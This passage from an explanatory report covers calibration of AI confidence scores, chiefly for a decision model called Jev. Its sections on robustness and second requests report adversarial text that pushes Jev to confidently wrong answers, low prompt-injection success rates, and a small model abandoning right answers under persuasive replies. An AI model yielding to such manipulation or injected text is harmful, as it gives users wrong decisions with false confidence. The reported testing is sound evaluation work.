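where s is the model's score for its answer, such as the logarithm of the odds, ln[r/(1 − r)]. The extra number β moves all the scores up or down together, which temperature scaling can't do. With α = 0.98 and β = −0.63, the firm's three bands become 0.98, 0.85 and 0.55. Only band B is still off, by about 3 points.

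*Isotonic regression* assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises, and fits a step-shaped curve that never goes down. Suppose two equally large groups of answers have confidences of 0.80 and 0.85, but 84% of the first group are right and only 80% of the second. The method merges the groups and gives both a confidence of 0.82. It can fit distortions of almost any shape, but it can also fit chance patterns in a small sample, and it may give a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 where the sample happened to contain only wrong or only right answers.

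More flexible methods of correcting confidence need more labels. Khan and Misri sorted 1,065 test questions into groups by type and number of options and fitted a separate correction for each group. Temperature scaling was close to its best with 10 labels per group. Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression needed about 20, 40 and 80 to do comparably well. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling was the most accurate. Both the questions and their reference labels came from language models, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact numbers.

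After recalibration, every message in band C has a confidence of 0.55, but the firm still doesn't know which 45% of the labels are wrong. If accuracy falls as confidence rises, isotonic regression will give every message the same confidence, which matches the average accuracy but doesn't help the firm choose which messages to check.

### Testing on cases the correction hasn't used

Histogram binning sets each band's confidence to the accuracy measured in that band, so its ECE is always zero when calculated with the same bands on the cases used to fit it. The firm therefore has to test any correction on other cases. It can set aside part of its sample or, if labels are scarce, use cross-fitting. In cross-fitting, the firm splits the sample into, say, five parts and corrects each part with a formula fitted on the other four.

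Related cases should stay in the same part of the data. Twenty messages from one customer about one lost parcel are nearly a single case, and splitting them up would mean testing the correction on nearly the same case used to fit it. Li dealt with a similar problem by treating all the questions about one article as a unit when calculating margins of error.

A random split also can't show what happens when new kinds of message arrive. Khan and Misri's correction reduced Laya's average ECE across groups from 0.143 to 0.073 when they split the questions at random. The average was 0.099 when they held out each of their seven test collections in turn. Of 33 versions of the model, the correction helped 31 on random splits but only 21 when a whole collection was held out.

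The same care applies to thresholds. If the firm tries fifty thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, part of that threshold's success is luck, and its error rate will probably be higher on new messages. Deußer and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,000 separate examples per dataset and then kept them fixed. Compared with the default threshold of 0.5, most results improved, some greatly, but one model became slightly worse at detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules. Li went further and recorded the pass marks with the Open Science Framework, an online research registry, before the model answered any test questions.

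### How the figures can mislead

*The choice of bands affects the result.* With too few bands, errors in opposite directions cancel within a band, and with too many, each has too few cases. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on one test differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bands. The model mostly stated a few round figures, such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a boundary moved many answers at once. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that changing the number of bands can even reverse which of two models looks better calibrated. But *Beyond the Final Layer* reached the same conclusions with anything from 5 to 25 bands. One remedy, used in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), is to put an equal number of answers in each band, with about 11 bands for 1,000 answers. The firm should at least repeat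 the calculation with a different number of bands before it relies on a small difference.

Coarse confidence figures also limit the choice of threshold. If a model gives 4,000 messages a confidence of exactly 0.95, the firm has to accept all of them or none, unless it uses other information to separate them.

*A good overall figure can hide poor results for one group.* Suppose 400 of the 4,000 messages in band A are in Portuguese and only 88% of their labels are right. Band A as a whole is still 98% right, but the Portuguese messages, a tenth of the total, account for 48 of its 80 errors. Overconfidence in one group can also offset underconfidence in another. Laya's overall ECE was 0.073 because it was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on the more numerous questions with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised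 the overall ECE to 0.173. Tang and Zheng cite a study of Jev in which the overall ECE was 0.047 but the median across the separate tests was 0.168.

Khan and Misri also measured how this affects a threshold, aiming to accept as many of Laya's answers as possible with about 10% errors. A single threshold for all questions accepted only 6.9% of the answers. After they corrected the confidence in each group, it accepted 46.3%. Setting a separate threshold for each group, without correcting the confidence, accepted 45.4%. So a firm that uses confidence only to decide which answers to accept may not need recalibration if it sets a threshold for each group.

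*Rare labels need their own test.* Suppose 20 of the firm's 10,000 daily messages threaten legal action. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about two, which is too few to measure anything. The firm would have to sample more heavily from messages that the model or a keyword search flags, and also check some of the rest for threats that both missed. Even if Jev gave every harmless message its lowest probability, 1%, the probabilities would add up to about 100 threats a day instead of 20. When Deußer and colleagues asked Jev about many labels at once, most of them rare, its average probability was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied.

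*The reference labels may be wrong.* Suppose the reviewers mark 3% of the model's right labels as wrong and 10% of its wrong labels as right. In band A, they would count 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 95.3% as right, raising the apparent error rate from 2% to 4.7%. In band C, they would count 57.9% as right instead of 55%, making the worst band look better than it is. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that neither labelling more cases nor taking a majority vote generally removes this bias. Recalibrating to such labels can make the confidence figures worse.

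If the firm knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct its accuracy estimate. It takes the share of all labels that reviewers mark as right and subtracts the share of wrong labels that they mark as right. It then divides the result by the share of right labels that they mark as right minus the share of wrong labels that they mark as right. For band A, (0.953 − 0.10)/(0.97 − 0.10) gives 0.98 again. Hanada and Futami's method can also estimate the reviewers' error rates from several reviewers' answers to the same cases, if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. This assumption fails when the same confusing message misleads all of them. The correction also assumes that reviewers are no more likely to make a mistake when the model's confidence is low, although messages that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. *Confidence Calibration of Deep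 Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a wrong reference label can match the model's wrong answer, which then counts as right. This is a particular danger if the model learned from the same clerks who supply the reference labels.

*Repeated runs can differ.* In one study that Tang and Zheng review, 4 of Jev's 510 labels changed when the researchers sent the same requests again. Small changes in confidence can also push a message across the threshold. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran every question three times and reported how much the scores varied. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, asked each question ten times and tested the average probability. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of how the model tends to answer, but a firm that will ask only once per message should test single answers. Porcedda also found that Jev's probabilities were much closer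 to the truth when the question asked for the probability of a statement than when it offered "True" and "False" as options. A correction fitted on one form of question may therefore be wrong for another.

### What to report

Tang and Zheng made a 14-item checklist from the weaknesses they found in early papers on decision models. They counted how many papers met each of nine items, leaving out papers where the item didn't apply or the answer was unclear.

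| What to report | Papers that did |
|---|---|
| A comparison with option probabilities read from an ordinary language model | 5 of 26 |
| A comparison with a cheap text-writing model, if doubtful cases go to another model | 1 of 5 |
| A comparison with a model trained for the task, if there are enough labels | 7 of 13 |
| How widely models' scores differ on the test, since nearly all may do well on an easy one | Not counted |
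| Whether individual answers hold up when the request is repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26 |
| Whether answers survive a change in the names of the options | 1 of 27 |
| Where the texts and reference labels came from | Not counted |
| The exact model version and the date of the test | Not counted |
| Margins of error or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| Any choices made after seeing the test results | Not counted |
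| A measure of calibration, if anyone will use the probabilities | 13 of 17 |
| Accuracy among the most confident answers, task by task | Not counted |
| Thresholds fixed beforehand or fitted on separate data | 7 of 7 |
| Response times with and without stored answers to repeated requests | 3 of 20 |

The papers appeared within six days of one another, just after Jev's release, so the counts describe hurried work. The perfect score for thresholds also excludes three papers that didn't explain how they chose theirs.

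Testing whether a model is swayed by the names of the options takes little work, but only one paper did it. Its researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions, so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581 because it tended to follow the name instead of the definition. The firm could run a similar test by replacing "billing" and "sales" with neutral codes, keeping the descriptions, and counting how many labels change.

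## How well the quick answers of current systems hold up

Researchers have tested Jev more than any other decision model. Deußer and colleagues, at the University of Bonn and the Lamarr Institute, ran the broadest test, using questions from 37 public datasets that range from film reviews and banking queries to exams and German contract clauses. They wrote one request template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from outside the test data and then left it unchanged. They sent the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probabilities those models gave to the options.

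When Jev chose among options, its stated probabilities were usually close to its accuracy. Over 279,925 such answers from 22 datasets, the expected calibration error was 2.8 percentage points. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, but the median dataset also had an error of 2.8 points. The average over datasets was higher, at 6.1 points, because Jev was poorly calibrated on a few of them. Jev tended to be most overconfident on the datasets where it was least accurate, and the rank correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.83.

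| Dataset | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, most confident half | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions in 122 languages and dialects (Belebele) | 86.7% | 98.7% | 1.5 |
| Topics of sentences in 205 languages and dialects (SIB-200) | 81.5% | 98.2% | 4.5 |
| Banking queries (Banking77) | 79.7% | 96.3% | 8.7 |
| Whether one text follows from another, in examples written to fool models (ANLI) | 73.9% | 86.9% | 10.2 |
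| Emotions in short texts (Emotion) | 58.5% | 73.3% | 27.9 |

The confident half of the answers was more accurate on every dataset in the table, so a user could use confidence to choose which answers to check. But on the emotion texts, more than a quarter of the confident answers were wrong. The poor reference labels may account for some of those errors, but raising the threshold still wouldn't make this task safe to automate.

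Qwen did about as well as Jev, with accuracy within 2 points on the four datasets where Deußer and colleagues compared the confident halves. Averaged over 33 datasets, including those with yes/no questions, the calibration error was 7.4 points for Jev, 7.5 for Qwen and 18.4 for Gemma. Good calibration is therefore possible without a specialised decision model, but not every open model has it.

### Yes/no questions, many labels and other languages

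Jev made the opposite error on single yes/no questions. Across eight datasets, it gave "yes" an average probability of 46.5%, but "yes" was correct 51.8% of the time. One of these datasets has 116 messages, some of which try to override a chatbot's instructions. With a threshold of 0.5, Jev raised no false alarms but missed half of the attacks. Its probabilities ranked attacks above harmless messages almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982), so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks.

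Jev's probabilities were far too high when a request asked about many labels at once. For example, only one or two of 28 emotions usually apply to a text, but Jev can't take this into account. Better thresholds also helped with this problem. For unfair clauses in terms of service, they raised F1, a score that reflects both missed clauses and false alarms (1 is perfect), from 0.50 to 0.75. They didn't help with clauses that are void under German law, because Jev's probabilities didn't separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any threshold to work well.

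Accuracy also depends on the language of the text. Jev answered 97.2% of the reading questions correctly in English, and the median over all 122 languages and dialects was 91.1%. In Nigerian Fulfulde it scored 37.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Its confidence didn't fall as much as its accuracy. On a set of inference questions in English, French and 16 African languages, its calibration error was 16.5 points.

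### An exam that Jev may have seen

Some of Jev's best results may overstate its ability. On MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, Jev answered 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions correctly, compared with 91.3% of the rest. This is odd for a model that writes no working, and TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses. Qwen showed the expected pattern, answering 74.7% of the calculation-heavy questions correctly and 83.0% of the rest. Jev also did worse on calculations in a Chinese exam set.

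Deußer and colleagues tested in two ways whether Jev had memorised the answers. Accuracy stayed at 94.3% when they moved every answer to a different letter. It fell to 31.5%, close to guessing, when they removed the questions and left only the options. So Jev hadn't simply memorised the letters or recognised the correct options. It could still have learned whole questions with their answers, which the researchers consider the most plausible explanation. Changing the numbers in the problems would be a better test, but they haven't run it.

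The same doubt applies to other long-established English tests, which may also have been in the model's training data. A model that remembers an answer can be accurate and rightly confident, which makes its calibration look better than it would be on new questions. The firm's own messages are a fairer test because they have never been public.

### When one answer leads to the next

Deußer and colleagues also had Jev play five kinds of text-based game, choosing one action at a time. In blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best move, 90.0% of its decisions were optimal. It was right more often when it was more confident, in 99.9% of the 3,167 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.9 and 72.7% of the 1,926 with a confidence below 0.6.

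Jev did much worse when it had to keep track of what it had already tried. In 134 games about household chores, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, Jev completed 35.1%, Qwen 54.5% and a program written for the task 90.3%. Nearly half of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two, although each request listed every earlier step and its result. Jev's average confidence was 43%, but it chose the same action as the program only 17.9% of the time. The program searches rooms in a fixed order, and another order can be just as good, so the gap somewhat overstates Jev's overconfidence.

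In another game, the player crosses a frozen lake and may slip sideways into a hole. Jev nearly always headed straight for the goal, and its average confidence was 70% in correct moves and 69% in wrong ones. The problem largely disappeared when each option included where the player could land. A user who needs several decisions in a row can therefore put the consequences into the options and have ordinary software record what has already failed.

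### Tests on particular jobs

Tang and Zheng describe an audit in which Rafe and Das used Jev to extract facts from police accounts of road crashes. Compared with 2,416 human judgements, Jev's probabilities were too high on average, implying that 4.8% of the facts applied when 2.7% did. They were also not extreme enough. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, was 1.63, so correcting the probabilities roughly means multiplying the logarithm of the stated odds by 1.63. Leaving aside any general shift up or down, a stated 80% should be about 90%, and a stated 5% should be under 1%. Correcting the probabilities reduced the calibration error on other cases by a factor of 3.3.

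*More Features Are Not More Evidence* (Konak, 2026) tested whether Jev could name an activity from a description of five seconds of movement recorded by a phone or wrist sensor. With 20 summary numbers per recording, Jev's accuracy ranged from 7% to 18% across three datasets. Adding 12 more numbers lowered its accuracy, and Jev then answered "walking" for 1,794 of the 1,800 recordings. A conventional classifier trained on the same 32 numbers was right 71% to 89% of the time, so the numbers did contain enough information to identify the activity in most recordings.

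Jev's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. With the input that suited it best, which added a description in words, its top probability on the smartphone recordings averaged 58%, while its accuracy was 24%. Its probabilities were also only slightly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68). In 86 of the 5,400 responses, the probabilities were invalid, for example because they didn't add up to 1, so a firm should check them before any software acts on them.

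*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated seven published political-science studies, using tasks such as sorting tweets and classifying terrorist attacks. It compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model from OpenAI. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than those read from Luna's output on each of eight tasks with human labels. On one task, comparing political parties, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, compared with 18% of Jev's.

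Jev was not consistently better calibrated than Qwen. Whether it was better calibrated than Luna depended on how the researchers obtained Luna's probabilities. When Luna wrote them out for the terrorist attacks, they were better calibrated than Jev's. Luna was more accurate on tweets from 2023 (84.2% against 76.2%), while Jev was slightly more accurate on the attacks (71.5% against 70.9%). Jev answered in 0.09 to 0.27 seconds and Luna in 0.75 to 1.04. At OpenAI's lower price for answers that can wait up to a day, Luna cost less than Jev on six of the seven main tasks and about the same on the other.

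Studies that report Jev matching stronger models often used tests that were too easy to separate them. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, Jev and several rivals each got all 100 answers right. On one harder benchmark, Jev was 14.6 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra at judging which of two answers was better, and on the difficult part of another it was 19.8 points less accurate.

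### Probabilities that contradict one another

A model can be well calibrated on one form of a question and still contradict itself on another. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took 160 texts, each with three possible labels, and asked whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The model's two probabilities should add up to 100%, which anyone can check without knowing the right answer.

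The probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 100%, but Jev's totals were off by 6.4 points on average. Variation between identical requests explained only about a fifth of that gap. Qwen's totals were off by 29.3 points when the researchers read its probabilities from its scores, and by 12.2 points when it wrote them out. In 32 of 480 pairs, Jev's two answers fell on the same side of 50%, so software with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted both the statement and its opposite, or rejected both. When the researchers asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 114% on average.

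Porcedda compared Jev's probabilities with exact ones on 365 questions based on 92 problems, such as working out a probability from counts or from successive pieces of evidence. When Porcedda asked how likely a statement was, Jev missed the true probability by 8.2 percentage points on average. When the options were "True" and "False", it missed by 23.6 points, mostly by giving "True" too high a probability.

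Porcedda suggests that Jev behaves as if it had a third answer, "uncertain", and split that answer's probability between "True" and "False". Correcting for this halved the average error, but the correction was derived from the same problems and needs testing on others. A simpler explanation is that Jev may be reporting how sure it is that "True" is the better of the two options, as it is when a statement is 70% likely. Either way, software that treats the figure as the probability that the statement is true will make mistakes. In Porcedda's worked example, Jev gives "True" 63%, but the corrected probability is 40%, which reverses the decision.

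### Newer decision models

Rivals to Jev appeared within weeks. The Decision Index, a ranking hosted by the AI platform Hugging Face, scores decision models on questions its maintainers keep secret. Allahyar and colleagues report that their model, GLiDE, ranked first of 225 in the edition of 22 October 2026. The index's maintainers did the scoring, but GLiDE's developers chose which comparisons to present.

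| Model | Score | ECE (points) | Wrong answers given at least 95% confidence, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiDE V1.2 | 71.5 | 2.0 | 0.72% |
| Jeffan-31B | 69.8 | 4.7 | 1.64% |
| mammoth-1 | 68.4 | 4.1 | 1.37% |
| Jev 1.14 | 60.2 | 8.0 | 2.65% |

On 10,000 questions like these, a user would get about 265 highly confident errors from Jev and 72 from GLiDE. But GLiDE's Brier score was slightly worse than mammoth-1's (0.257 against 0.238), because mammoth-1 was a little more accurate on the questions used to test calibration. GLiDE's calibration error also varied by subject, from 1.8 points on language tasks to 7.5 on knowledge tasks.

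Jev's 8.0 points and the much better 2.8 that Deußer and colleagues measured come from different questions, so the gap doesn't show that version 1.14 is worse than 1.13. The two results do show that a single calibration figure is a poor guide to calibration on other work.

The rankings are also changing quickly. By 12 November, more computation per answer and further averaging of trained models had raised GLiDE's score to 73.4, then second among 300 models. On another ranking, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, GLiDE V1.2 was third in mid-November, 0.1 points behind the leader, which is too small a gap to give a buyer much reason to choose between the top models. Jev was about 6 points lower, slightly ahead of Google's decision model and further ahead of Microsoft's and OpenAI's.

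### Confidence stated by chat models

Chat models usually state their confidence in words or numbers, and these estimates vary widely in quality. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds. The questions required a model to picture moving objects, do precise calculations, give a particular word from a well-known book, or answer something it had no way to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

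Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, even though some of them were reasonably accurate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, despite being newer than several models that beat it.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. This contrast is thin at the top of the table, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied for the best Brier score, which in any case also reflects accuracy. The models that did worse than guessing are better evidence that a capable model can state misleading confidence.

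GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, with high effort. Only the low setting resembles a quick answer, and even then the model could reason before replying. One volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but a single person can't represent people in general.

On questions whose answers the models couldn't know, many correctly stated about 25% confidence but were right more often than that. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the researchers intended. The models could be too cautious as well as too confident, like those in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), so subtracting a fixed amount from every stated percentage would make some of them less accurate.

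### How much a small change to the request matters

Tang and Zheng also bring together studies that changed something in the request that shouldn't have affected the answer.

| Change to the request | Effect on Jev |
|---|---|
| Sending it again unchanged | At most 1.33% of decisions changed |
| Adding neutral text | 2.2% of correct decisions changed |
| Adding one passage aimed at a particular wrong option | 16.9% of correct decisions changed |
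| Adding text optimised to cause an error | 61.4% of correct decisions changed |
| Asking for a rating on a scale instead of a choice | Accuracy on graded criteria changed by up to 10.5 points |

Repeating a request or adding harmless text makes little difference to most decisions. Option names matter much more. Swapping the "yes" and "no" labels caused problems for Jev, and in the same study it changed 76.9% of decisions by one open decision model and 19.5% by another.

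The optimised text is a more serious problem because it left the correct answer unchanged but still led Jev to choose wrong options with high confidence. With this text added, Jev gave a wrong option a probability of at least 0.7 in 45% of the decisions it had originally got right. A firm with a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted all of these wrong answers. Ordinary customers don't write such text, but someone seeking a fraudulent refund might. Direct attempts to slip instructions into the input worked only 1.8% of the time, or 3.5% when the attackers used Jev's scores to improve them.

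Confidence can also be unreliable on hard questions that nobody has tampered with, where a user would most like a warning. In one test, Jev's confidence averaged 77.8% when it called the wrong software tool. In another, Jev graded answers against detailed criteria. Its confidence separated right grades from wrong ones only weakly (AUROC 0.57 to 0.70), and no better than chance on one set of answers.

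### Should a buyer rely on the vendor's calibration claim?

TypeSafe says that its training aims for "epistemically honest probabilities", and there is a good case for taking this seriously. Deußer and colleagues, who had no stake in Jev's success, found an error of 5 points or less on 14 of the 22 datasets where it chose among options. Denney and DiGiuseppe found its probabilities better calibrated than those read from a commercial rival. Jev's ranking of its own answers was also useful on most ordinary tasks, which gives a firm with no labelled messages a starting point. Where errors do little harm, a probability that is off by a few points may not change any decision.

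Molas points out that no single set of probabilities can suit every customer's mix of messages. Buyers also can't examine how TypeSafe trained Jev. According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev with the average answer of two leading models, which can both be wrong. The independent tests found the largest errors on difficult tasks, and averaging over many easy tasks can hide those errors.

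The second case is stronger for anyone planning to use the percentages as they stand. The tests support using confidence to decide which answers to look at first, at least until the firm has its own data, but not treating a stated 92% as a 92% chance of being correct on untested work.

If the firm that sorts 10,000 messages a day took the confidence figures at face value, it would expect 1,180 wrong labels a day (1% of band A, 8% of band B and 30% of band C) but get 1,790. At $20 each, the 610 unexpected errors would cost $12,200 a day, while labelling a sample of 1,000 messages would cost $2,000 once. The sample wouldn't prevent any errors by itself, but the firm would learn from it that 45% of the labels in band C are wrong, not 30%.

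## What a second look by a machine adds

Checking a message costs the firm $2 if an employee does it and much less if a machine does. The firm can let the same model reason before it answers, ask the model whether its answer is right, or send the message to a stronger model. Reasoning or a stronger model can correct a wrong label, but can also replace a right label with a wrong one.

Suppose the firm runs the 3,000 messages in band C again with reasoning switched on, and 600 labels change. Of these, 400 go from wrong to right, 150 go from right to wrong, and 50 go from one wrong label to another. The firm has 250 fewer errors, which saves $5,000 a day at $20 each. Counting only the corrections would overstate the saving as $8,000. Reasoning is therefore worth buying if it costs no more than about $1.67 a message.

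### Letting the model reason for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and can build on them, which should help most when the answer has to be worked out. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev and GPT-6 Astra as judges of other models' answers. Jev replied in a single pass, while GPT-6 reasoned briefly first. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read from the text, for example by checking whether a supplied document supported an answer. It was 12.9 points behind on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. The two models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may explain only part of the gap.

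The gap also depended on difficulty. Li and colleagues sorted 4,850 items by how many of 13 other models got them wrong. Jev and GPT-6 each got more than 99% of the easiest items right and only 9.6% of the hardest, though many of the hardest have doubtful reference labels. GPT-6's whole advantage came from the items in between. If reasoning explains that advantage, it wouldn't help with messages that are obvious or that nobody could label.

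More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three low-priced language models grade texts against written criteria, first with default reasoning and then with high effort. High effort roughly doubled the cost of Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 325 to 675 times Jev's, but didn't change the study's main conclusions about how the models compared with Jev. In Confidence Bench, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort above standard didn't improve its Brier score either.

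A second request can also change answers for bad reasons. When Tran asked a small model to answer again, its accuracy hardly changed. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead sent another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, replies meant to talk it out of its answer. Far more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The calibration error of its answer probabilities rose from 6.4 to 26.4 points on trivia questions and from 7.3 to 21.6 on science questions. In the conversations where the model became more confident, it had replaced a right answer with a wrong one 23.7% of the time on average. A firm that wants a second opinion from the same model is therefore better off asking the question afresh, without suggesting that the first answer was wrong.

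### Confidence after reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes a model's confidence more reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues (2025) among those who found that extended reasoning can improve calibration. This is plausible because a model that tries one approach, finds a contradiction and starts again has evidence that the question is hard.

However, reasoning models can also be very confident in wrong answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had three small reasoning models answer each question in a mathematics set ten times. Fewer than 5% of the responses came with a stated confidence below 50%, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

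Wang and colleagues then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with a Brier reward of the kind described earlier. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They attribute this to the training, which can reward only the confidence levels the model produces. A model that nearly always gives 95% as its confidence rarely gives 40%, so it rarely learns when 40% would have scored better. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. When the researchers first trained the model on examples spread evenly over the whole range of confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved with all five reward methods they tried.

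People who read a model's reasoning may also judge its confidence from words such as "clearly" or "perhaps". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this wording matched the model's internal confidence. They had another model score how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared these scores with three estimates of internal confidence, based on token probabilities, the model's activations, and whether the model would write a consistent step if it tried again. Training a model to reason didn't by itself bring its wording closer to its internal confidence.

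One of the seven models, QwQ-32B, solved 86.9% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 11.2% of a set of expert questions, but its average decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. Decisiveness isn't a probability, so it needn't equal accuracy, but a reader could hardly have guessed from the tone that nearly nine in ten of its answers to the expert questions were wrong.

### Stopping the reasoning early

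Reasoning costs money for every token, and a model may reach its final answer long before it stops writing. Early stopping ends the reasoning once a signal suggests that more wouldn't help. For example, the software could pause the model every 200 tokens, request a provisional label, and stop when three labels in a row agree. It could also stop when the provisional label's probability passes a set level, or when a probe on the model's activations predicts that the label is right.

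The firm can choose a signal by letting the model reason to the end on labelled messages and recording the provisional label and each signal at every pause. It can then calculate what each stopping rule would have saved and lost. The figures below are invented.

| Rule | Right labels out of 1,000 | Average tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 800 | 1,000 |
| Stop at a probability of 0.9 | 795 | 400 |
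| Stop at a probability of 0.7 | 760 | 250 |

The middle rule uses 60% fewer tokens but produces five fewer correct labels. At $20 an error, those five labels cost $100, so the rule saves money only if the 600,000 tokens it avoids would cost more than that. With most models they would cost far less, so a firm with these figures would do better to let the model finish unless it needs faster answers.

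A good stopping signal predicts whether more reasoning would improve the answer, not whether the current answer is right. If a customer writes only "It's happened again", the label's probability may never reach 0.9, and the model will keep reasoning without improving the label. Stopping once the label is stable avoids this. Tran's probe seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer, so it might make a good stopping signal even though it predicted correctness poorly.

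The choice of confidence signal also matters. For QwQ-32B on the expert questions, Gani and colleagues' three estimates of confidence averaged 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61, so a threshold of 0.8 could stop the model often with one signal and rarely with another.

### Asking the model to verify its own answer

Asking a model whether its own answer is true, known as the P(True) method, takes one more pass and does not change the answer. It is useful only if the confidence figure it produces separates right answers from wrong ones better than the option probabilities the firm already has.

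*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) makes this comparison with five small open models on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives some of the AUROC figures, where 0.5 is chance. The answer probabilities come from the average log-probability of the tokens in each option.

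| Model and test | Answer probabilities | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

Self-verification helped Qwen-7B greatly on the science questions, where its answer probabilities were only slightly better than chance. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama was more likely to label its wrong answers true than its right ones. When Phalod reworded the request to ask Qwen-1.5B to "audit" the answer, the AUROC of its self-verification on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620, slightly above that of the answer probabilities.

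A second look may catch a model's slip, but it will probably miss a misconception the model has learned. The results fit this explanation, but Phalod warns that two tests can't establish it. The results also depend on what self-verification is compared with. On TruthfulQA, adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them often gave a better signal than self-verification, without an extra pass. The firm should try the free figures from the first pass before paying for a second.

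### Escalating to a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers everything, and a stronger model answers again only where the cheap one has low confidence. Li and colleagues built one from Jev and GPT-6 to judge which of two answers was better. They gave Jev each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities. If the average confidence was at least 0.9, they accepted Jev's verdict, and otherwise they used GPT-6's. GPT-6 didn't see Jev's verdict, which might have influenced its own. The researchers fixed the threshold before testing the cascade on 1,610 pairs. Most of the pairs came from RewardBench, a set of fairly ordinary comparisons, and the rest came from JudgeBench, a harder set.

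| Pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated | Fee, compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |

The cascade was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 overall and cost 41% as much. It escalated only 31.5% of the pairs, but GPT-6 cost more than average on those pairs. Jev's own fee was negligible. Tang and Zheng give less favourable figures, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, with the cascade at 92.5% accuracy against 93.1% for GPT-6 and 57% of the fee. In both sets of figures, the cascade was about as accurate as GPT-6 and much cheaper.

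The cascade saved the least money on the data where Jev was least accurate. On 570 pairs from two new sets, Jev alone was right on 76.1%. The cascade matched GPT-6's 90.2%, but with stricter thresholds it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

A cascade also depends on the first model being unsure when it is wrong. Li and colleagues tested this with pairs in which the worse answer was written more elaborately. Jev's accuracy was 76.6% on these pairs, compared with 85.4% when both answers had the same style, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Jev's confidence also predicted its errors less well. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the cascade would have been one percentage point less accurate than GPT-6 on these pairs. Using a machine to check drafts is riskier if the writer can make a weak answer look thorough.

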